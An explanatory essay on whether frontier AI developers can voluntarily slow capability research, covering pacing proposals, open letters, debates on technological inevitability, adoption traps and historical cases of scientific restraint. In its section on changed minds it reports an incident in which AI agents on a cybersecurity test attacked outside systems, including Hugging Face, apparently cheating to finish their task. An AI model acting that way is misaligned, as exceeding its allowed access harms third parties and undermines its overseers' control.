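# Can AI research be voluntarily limited? The obstacles to slowing capability development

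## What would it mean to limit AI research voluntarily?

A voluntary limit on AI research is a decision by AI developers to advance AI capabilities more slowly than they could, or to pause that work, without being legally required to. The decision rests mainly with a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they build many of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The limit applies to capability development, the work that enables models to do more. It normally does not cover research that makes models safer or applies them in fields such as medicine or law.

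The best-known early call for such a limit was an open letter in March 2023, which no major developer acted on. By autumn 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies and several of the chief executives had spoken in favour of being able to slow down in some form, though they did not all mean the same thing. Whether a limit is feasible depends a good deal on exactly what would slow or stop, which in turn depends on how companies make a model.

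### How companies make a frontier model

Developing AI takes data, methods, skilled staff and compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. For a leading system, these now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then filter and clean it. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, they run billions or trillions of these examples through the model. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Post-training then refines the model with narrower examples and with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good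 outputs and penalise bad ones. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Together, these steps make up a training run. The company then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful requests, and deploys it. It can sell access to the public, release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or keep the model for its own staff.

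The training run that produces a finished model is only the last step of the research behind it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6 per cent of it going to final training runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on work such as trial runs at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but the pattern held across firms of very different size. So a company that cancels its next large run gives up a minority of its research. It can keep looking for methods that reach the same performance with less compute, known as algorithmic progress, and use them if it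 starts the run later.

AI already does part of this research. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) defines its full form as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point when it published the piece in June 2026, but its model Claude was by then writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster a model can make a small training program run. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up; Claude averaged about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. The models were still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

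Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum (quoted in Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It runs from models writing code for filtering data, which companies have had them do for years, to models building their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Anyone who wants to limit the practice has to draw a line somewhere in between.

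### Five things a limit could apply to

The easiest limit to picture is an agreement among developers not to start training runs above a certain size, or to wait until a certain date before starting them. If research on methods continues in the meantime, such a limit may delay progress only slightly. Lifland, who models the pace of AI development at the AI Futures Project, estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the delay.

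A limit could instead apply to research into methods, for instance by capping the compute that a company may use for AI research and development. Lifland favours this approach. It would cover spending outside the final training runs, which Denain and Wu found to be the larger share.

A limit could also apply to a company's own use of its models for research. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He attaches high uncertainty to both estimates, which are more useful for comparing kinds of limits than as forecasts.

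Limiting public release, the stage that outsiders see, does the least to slow research. It keeps a model away from customers and from people who would misuse it, but the company can still use that model to help develop the next one.

Last, developers could limit capability itself by not developing any model above a certain level, by any method, until its safeguards meet some standard. Such a rule closes the gaps left by narrower limits, but it requires everyone to agree on how to measure capability and what counts as safe enough. Lifland and Amodei disagree about this approach, since Amodei sees more promise in such thresholds than in caps on research compute.

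### Slowing, pausing and banning

Pacing, in the sense that became common in 2026, means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping development. A pause is a temporary stop to some defined kind of development, and a moratorium is a pause that many parties observe. A ban has no end date but may include conditions for lifting it. These terms mean little unless one knows what is being limited. For example, a six-month pause on only the largest training runs might slow AI research as a whole less than strict pacing would.

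Restraint can also be unilateral or collective. It is unilateral when one developer holds back regardless of what its rivals do, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work on its Astra model in August 2026, which Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It is collective when several developers hold back, either by agreement or because each expects the others to do the same. Governments can support either kind by permitting companies to coordinate, writing the limit into law, or negotiating with other states. A legal limit is no longer voluntary for a company that dislikes it, but companies may ask for one precisely because it would bind their competitors. A good part of the debate in 2026 concerned such requests.

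### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other research and products already on the market could continue.

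No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as still charging ahead, though it credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. After a year, Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. He concluded that safety would have to come from outside the companies. The episode is weaker evidence against voluntary limits in general than it seems, because the signatories made the participation of all key actors a condition but had no means of bringing those actors together, and no company had reason to think that the others would comply.

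The Institute's next large appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, dropped the time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed, but signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

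In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies issued a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need the option to slow development, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. They asked the US government only to support an international effort to build the technical and governmental tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

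Those who signed the statement wanted the option of a slowdown to exist, but were not asking for one now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought it drew so much support mainly because people could sign whatever they believed about using that option. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction, complained in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that it was still "softpedaling". Most employees at the leading laboratories did not sign. A count in the same post, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, with senior staff heavily represented.

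John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

### Why some who rejected a pause came to support pacing

Amodei (2026) gave the fullest account of a change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that the proposals of 2023 made little sense at the time because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment, that is, whether their behaviour matches what their developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models do show the relevant failures, so researchers can learn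 from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment.

This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it does not fully answer the 2023 letter. Its signatories proposed writing common safety rules and setting up outside audits, neither of which required models capable of deception. The first step of Amodei's own 2026 plan was similar. It would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to a developer.

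Two developments persuaded Amodei that the time had come. The first was that AI, he writes, had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that July, in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test attacked systems outside their task, including those of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do far more damage.

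It is debatable how much the Hugging Face incident proves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), objected to the word "rogue" because the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. On that reading, the agent was not malicious, but its behaviour is no easier to control. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called the incident the most severe activity of its kind by its models so far and attributed it mainly to a research model that it used only internally. A limit on public release would therefore not have applied to that model.

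Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have called a forced slowdown premature before the incident, but that afterwards OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe alignment problems. He also quotes a commenter who thought slowing down was pointless until he saw how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers. On that view, six months in 2026 allow far more safety work than six months did in the days of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

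In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, to slow the AI race. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. He also questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

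For Amodei, pacing means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. It does not mean halting model training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks developers can build it safely. His company had been slightly more open to a pause in June, when it said it would support a coordinated international one under certain conditions, according to the blog post *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

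Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from much the same worries. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. The two disagree because they have different views of how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than Chinese developers would need to reach the present American level.

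## Once a capability exists, must people and societies adopt it?

Many people reject proposals to slow AI because they think somebody will always build whatever can be built, and that everyone else will then have to use it. These two claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without the other. Only the first bears directly on whether developers can limit research.

### Will people build everything that they can?

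The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the claim about building. He named it in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) and restated it in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding one field rather than another may bring some capabilities sooner, but general advances in instruments and understanding keep making the neglected routes easier, until even a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom allows that the conjecture may be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something they could.

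The conjecture sets no timeline and would be just as true if advanced AI arrived in two centuries as in two years, so it is hardly an argument against a slowdown. It is a more serious problem for a permanent ban on AI alone, because Bostrom's condition concerns science and technology as a whole. If chips and mathematics went on improving during a ban, AI would become steadily cheaper to develop, and the ban would have to restrain smaller and smaller groups.

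The claim that people will adopt a useful technology soon, and not just eventually, needs a reason why they cannot delay it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one, called military–economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies adopt technologies for many reasons, including religion and taste, but those whose choices leave them weaker or poorer lose ground to rivals, so competition narrows the range of paths that societies can follow for long. Dafoe thought that this holds only under some conditions, and that it depends above all on the scale being studied. There is plenty of free choice in a single firm over five years, but much less among many states over several centuries. A delay of a year or two by a few AI companies is closer to the first case, although rivalry between the United States and China makes it more like the second.

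Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. If so, leaders feel more pressure to adopt technology quickly in some periods than in others.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes much further, arguing that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Much of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same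 way to smelt aluminium. Societies with no contact with each other independently developed writing, irrigation and bureaucracy. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

This evidence is selective, because a list of inventions leaves out whatever people could have invented but did not, and it doesn't show how late some of the inventions came. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time, so a lack of demand does not explain the delay.

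The wheel is another awkward case. Barnett and colleagues count it among the technologies that civilisations developed independently of one another. Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built long, straight, paved roads. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draft animals, but Drago answers that wheelbarrows and handcarts do not need any. He also doubts that the timing of today's AI was fixed. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return.

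#### Technologies that people held back

Grace, who works on AI forecasting, lists valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, and the cloning and genetic modification of humans. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has kept a separate list of technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives.

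Several of Grace's examples are cases of delay rather than refusal, and some, such as fracking and modified crops, are big industries in certain countries. Even so, they count against the idea that economic incentives always win quickly. Human genetic modification is especially interesting because, as far as Grace knows, countries have barely pursued it despite having no explicit agreement with one another, and although it might make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him. (Scientists' own moratoria, such as the one on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, belong to the history of restraint in other sciences.)

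Barnett and colleagues expected this kind of reply. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants could do the same job for nearly the same price. They accept human cloning as a counterexample but note that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think the real test is a technology that has no substitute and brings benefits quickly. Their model case is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them.

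Drago objects that this claim is much narrower than the original and that nobody could prove it wrong, because whenever people decline to build something, a defender can say that its advantage cannot have been decisive. The objection is fair unless defenders say beforehand which technologies count, and even then history offers few tests. Nuclear weapons provide mixed evidence, since nine countries have them, but a larger number have the industry and expertise to make them and have chosen not to.

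Another weakness is that incentives depend on what people believe. Grace argues that if a certain kind of AI would be ruinous for whoever built it, it is not a valuable technology, and no economic force would push a well-informed person to build it. Someone might still build it by mistake, or because the danger seemed small compared with the reward. This leaves a role for evidence and persuasion that a theory of fixed paths does not. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit makes a broader version of this point about the Mechanize essay. Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argues that it could become more so, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its route through the possible technologies. This is more a hope than a finding, but Barnett and colleagues give no argument that the capacity for collective choice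 must stay at its present level.

One can also believe that technology shapes society without believing that technologies arrive in a fixed order. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, is by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks that how a society produces things, such as whether it grows rice, which needs irrigation, predicts a good deal about it. This view concerns the effects of technologies once people have them.

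The two camps disagree less about a slowdown than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and deny only that they can forgo it permanently. Pacing would require only a delay. Grace suspects that people who think about AI tend to treat a pause that cannot last forever as no pause at all. A two-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone who, like Amodei, thinks safety researchers could use the time well.

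### How adoption becomes hard to refuse

Bostrom adds, alongside his conjecture, that people who obtain a capability may use it in various ways or not at all. So even if developers were bound to build ever more capable AI, it would not follow that everyone else must adopt it.

The simplest part of that argument is that individuals benefit from adopting the technology. The UCLA Anderson Review, summarizing research on how households use ChatGPT, gives the example of fixing a leaky tap. Finding out how used to take 20 to 30 minutes of reading forums and watching videos, but a chatbot can diagnose the fault and write out the repair in under two minutes. Nobody has to compel people to use a tool that saves them that much time. The households that don't use it are mostly older and poorer, and the gap between them and other households is growing.

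People are also influenced by what others adopt. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experimental paper on social norms and AI, cites a 2018 finding that seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Some people will start alone, while others wait until one person or a group has started, so a small change at the beginning can decide whether a practice spreads or dies out. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies this idea of critical mass to AI, along with the economist Brian Arthur's work on lock-in. Arthur showed that once most people use an inferior product, it can be worth more to the next buyer than a better one, because of what users have already learned, how many other people use it and the lower cost of making it in bulk.

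Competition puts pressure on people to use a technology whether or not they like it. If most applicants for a job use AI to write more and better applications, someone who refuses has a worse chance than before, even if the number of jobs stays the same. Employers can also require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected all of them to use AI, that their use of it would become part of performance reviews, and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work.

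People come to depend on a capability after they adopt it, which makes it harder to give up. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but it fits what one would expect if people lose a skill they stop practising. If the doctors did lose skill, switching the software off would not be enough to restore the earlier detection rate.

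Even so, adoption is not automatic. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model of health AI in which a population of doctors can settle into either of two stable states, one where everybody adopts the system fully and one where everybody adopts it partially. Most starting points lead to partial adoption, partly because doctors who expect their organisation to keep the productivity gains have little reason to make the effort. In the model, any attempt to increase adoption that pushes real use above a threshold, even temporarily, makes later attempts permanently easier. These results are theoretical rather than observed, but they suggest that people resist AI most successfully when somebody else gets the benefit, and that their resistance may weaken with each attempt to overcome it.

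### An experiment on wanting a product not to exist

If people adopt something partly because others have, their use of it is poor evidence that they are glad it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), the economists Bursztyn, Handel and two colleagues measured the difference between using a platform and being glad it exists. They ran online experiments about TikTok and Instagram in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges.

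The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They told students that they might later draw an amount at random and make a real offer. A student would receive the offer only if their earlier answers meant that they would accept it, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Active users wanted $55 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists usually take this kind of result as proof that a product benefits its users.

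Next, the students had to imagine that the researchers had already offered all the other participants at their university money to deactivate their accounts. The average payment students wanted for leaving fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, because a network with fewer friends on it is worth less.

Finally, students said whether they would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate their accounts. The average valuations, which had been positive, were now negative. TikTok users would pay $24 on average, and Instagram users $6, for the whole group to leave. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence. Students who did not use the apps disliked them more, and 83 per cent of those not on TikTok would pay to be rid of it on campus.

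A little algebra shows how someone can want $55 to leave an app that they would pay to abolish. Let X be the share of other people who use it and p its price. Write u(1, X) for what a person gets from using the app and u(0, X) for what they get from staying off it, and set the value of a world in which nobody uses it, u(0, 0), at zero. The standard measure of a user's benefit is

u(1, X) − p − u(0, X),

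which compares using the app with being left out of it. The benefit of the app's existence is only u(1, X) − p. A person is caught in what the economists call a product market trap when

u(0, X) < u(1, X) − p < 0.

Users are worse off than if the app had never existed, but they would be even worse off if they alone stayed off it. With the averages for TikTok, $55 = −$24 − u(0, X), so u(0, X), the value of being off the app while others use it, is about −$79. Most of the apparent value of using TikTok therefore comes from avoiding being the one left out. The same calculation for Instagram gives about −$53.

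As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise with map and navigation apps. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of these apps, so the result for social media was not simply a product of the method or of hostility to technology companies. The researchers also asked users who wished the platforms were gone why they stayed. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief, reports that 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

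The evidence that many students are caught in a trap seems strong, but the size of the trap is much less certain. Only 57 per cent of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may well have been the keenest users. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at only about 45 per cent. When asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60 per cent who put a negative value on it in the paid exercise.

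#### How far the result carries over to AI

AI is probably a trap in some uses but not as a whole. The closest parallel to social media is competition for grades, jobs and promotion, where one person's use of AI lowers another's chances. The trap has the same structure there and may be stronger, since losing a job is worse than missing gossip. Much other use of AI is more like using map apps. A person who repairs a tap with a chatbot's help does not harm a neighbour who calls a plumber, and would gain nothing if everyone else stopped using chatbots. AI can also benefit people who never use it, through cheaper goods or new medicines, whereas in the experiment social media mostly harmed those who stayed away.

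In a smaller result from the same study, based on hypothetical survey questions, Bursztyn and colleagues found that a large share of consumers would like companies to release new versions of some products less often. People may feel obliged to keep up with each new model even though they would prefer slower releases. If so, they would welcome a limit that they could not impose on themselves.

### Heavy use and public unease

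More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, the number of adult users rose from 98 million in July 2025 to 115 million in March 2026, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The paper also estimates how much American adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean rose from $98 to $124.50 over the same period, but the median rose only from $3.40 to $11.40. By March 2026, half of the respondents would still have given up chatbots for $11.40 or less, while a minority would have demanded far more. These figures suggest that American society as a whole could still give up chatbots, though doing so was quickly becoming harder.

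Over the same period, the public did not come to like the pace of AI development. In October, AP-NORC (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, cited in Our World in Data (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos (2026), in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

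The polls show heavy use alongside unease, but they cannot establish that AI is a trap like the one on campus. A person can consistently find today's chatbots useful and worry about the systems of 2028, and AP-NORC asked about the speed of development, not whether people wished that chatbots did not exist. The Stanford figures match only the first step of the TikTok experiment, in which everyone else keeps using the product. To find out whether AI is such a trap, researchers would have to ask what people would pay for their whole university or profession to give it up together.

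The polls and the experiment do undermine the reverse argument, that because a billion people use AI, they must consent to faster progress. An American who uses AI daily because colleagues do may still support a limit that applies to everyone.

### Capabilities that people refused or dropped

In several cases, people have turned down a working technology that was within reach, which suggests that adoption is not irresistible. Each case, though, is less clear-cut than it first appears.

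**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of human beings, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban, but no cloned person has been confirmed there or anywhere else. Researchers in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so primates can be cloned, but nobody has shown that the method would be safe in humans. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a doctor who accepted such odds with human mothers and babies would face outrage and probably prison. People who want children also have other options, including in vitro fertilisation.

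**Supersonic airliners.** Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of an ordinary jet. The United States had already banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which closed off many of the most profitable routes. Only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft, and both retired it in 2003. Public opposition contributed to its commercial failure, but so did fuel costs and cheaper fares on slower planes. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the overland ban, so the rejection of supersonic travel may prove temporary.

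Austria finished building a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters decided by a narrow majority never to switch it on. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany passed a phase-out law in 2002, changed course more than once, and shut its last three plants in April 2023. All three countries met their electricity needs from other sources, and Italy imported electricity from France, which generates most of its own from nuclear plants. Belgium also passed a phase-out law but repealed it in 2025.

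Farmers in the Americas have grown genetically modified crops on a huge scale since the 1990s. Farmers in the European Union may grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is grown in Spain. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory even when the Union has approved a crop, and more than half have done so. But Europe still imports large quantities of soya for animal feed, much of it genetically modified.

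### What made refusal last, and whether AI is similar

In each of these cases people had a tolerable substitute. This supports Barnett and colleagues, who would add that nothing can replace a machine able to do any job. But a limit on capability development would not require anyone to go without AI. The substitute for next year's model is this year's, which people already have and know how to use. How hard it would be to refuse the new model depends on how much better it is. Although the gap between successive models may matter a great deal in fields such as cybersecurity, the older model would do for most everyday purposes.

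The disadvantages of refusing were also small or slow to appear. A country without human cloning suffers no noticeable economic loss, and higher electricity prices hurt gradually. AI is harder to refuse because a company that uses it to write software faster gains within weeks, and a military that falls behind may fear that it has no time to catch up. Dafoe's mechanism applies most strongly to technologies that give such a fast advantage, and none of the four cases comes close to that.

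Nobody runs a nuclear plant or an airline in secret, and farmers need approved seed, so authorities could find these activities and stop them. Frontier AI is similar before release, since only a few companies can train the largest models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. The similarity weakens after release, because nobody can retrieve the copies of an open-weight model if the developer or the public later changes its mind.

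Finally, refusal was easiest where few people had begun to depend on the technology. Human cloning had no users to object, the Austrian reactor had never supplied electricity, and Concorde served a small number of wealthy travellers. Germany, which had a working nuclear industry, needed 21 years after its first phase-out law to close its last reactor. Nobody yet depends on AI models that have not been built, whereas existing models have a vast number of users and employers who have reorganised work around them.

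### If people cannot refuse AI later, when should they act?

If the pessimists are right that nobody can resist a capability once it is on the market, people who fear it would have to act while it is still a research project. That is a reason to limit research, for anyone who thinks the consequences of adoption would be bad enough, and it does not prove that such limits are impossible. Proving that would require evidence about the people who do the research and fund it.

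There are also far fewer people deciding whether to build a capability than whether to use it. A campaign to persuade a billion users to abstain would face every pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, while only a handful of companies decide whether to train the next frontier model. Those companies put strong pressure on one another, but they have more options than a billion strangers do because they are few enough to watch and talk to each other.

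In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem with acting early: while a technology is new and easy to change, people do not know enough about its effects to say what should change, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Amodei rejected the pause proposed in 2023 for a similar reason. If he is right that researchers can now learn from the failures of present models, this is an unusually good time for a limit, though the same reasoning would always favour waiting a little longer for better evidence.

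Research and adoption are also not as separate as they must be for the argument to hold. Investors pay for training runs because they expect customers, so they put more money into products that will be harder to refuse. The researchers who build a new frontier model are also usually the first to adopt it, as Anthropic's use of Claude illustrates. A laboratory that stopped using its newest model while its rivals kept using theirs would be in much the same position as a student who quits TikTok while classmates keep using it.

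## Have other sciences held back their own research?

Since the 1930s, scientists have stopped or concealed their own work several times because they thought it too dangerous. Supporters of limits on AI often cite this record. The 2023 open letter said that society had already paused other risky technologies, and its examples included heritable changes to human genes and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Five cases are documented well enough to compare with AI.

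### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was contrary to the spirit of science, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

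Szilard tried again in January 1939, after learning that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that physicists might have to stop publishing. He said a cable would follow if they agreed to stop. When Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" But in March, days after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi accepted that the majority should decide and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back Columbia's results.

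The plan let experiments continue. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a second American group promised to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the plan.

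Joliot refused in early April. The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a single letter that an American journal had already published. Weart, who used the physicists' papers and later interviews, found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues feared that others would publish first and get the credit, which would also bring the money for developing nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that the key finding was already public in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and the Columbia group published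 too.

A year later the physicists succeeded. Szilard withheld his paper on reactors and persuaded others to withhold theirs. In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a committee to which journal editors would send papers on fission before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth reports complete cooperation. The withheld results included Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

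By then France was falling to Germany, and most of the physicists saw themselves as on one side of a war. They stopped publishing their research but continued it, and American research on fission led to the bomb. The case is therefore a better precedent for AI companies keeping their methods secret than for slowing down, and secrecy already suits companies that want to stay ahead of their competitors.

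### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

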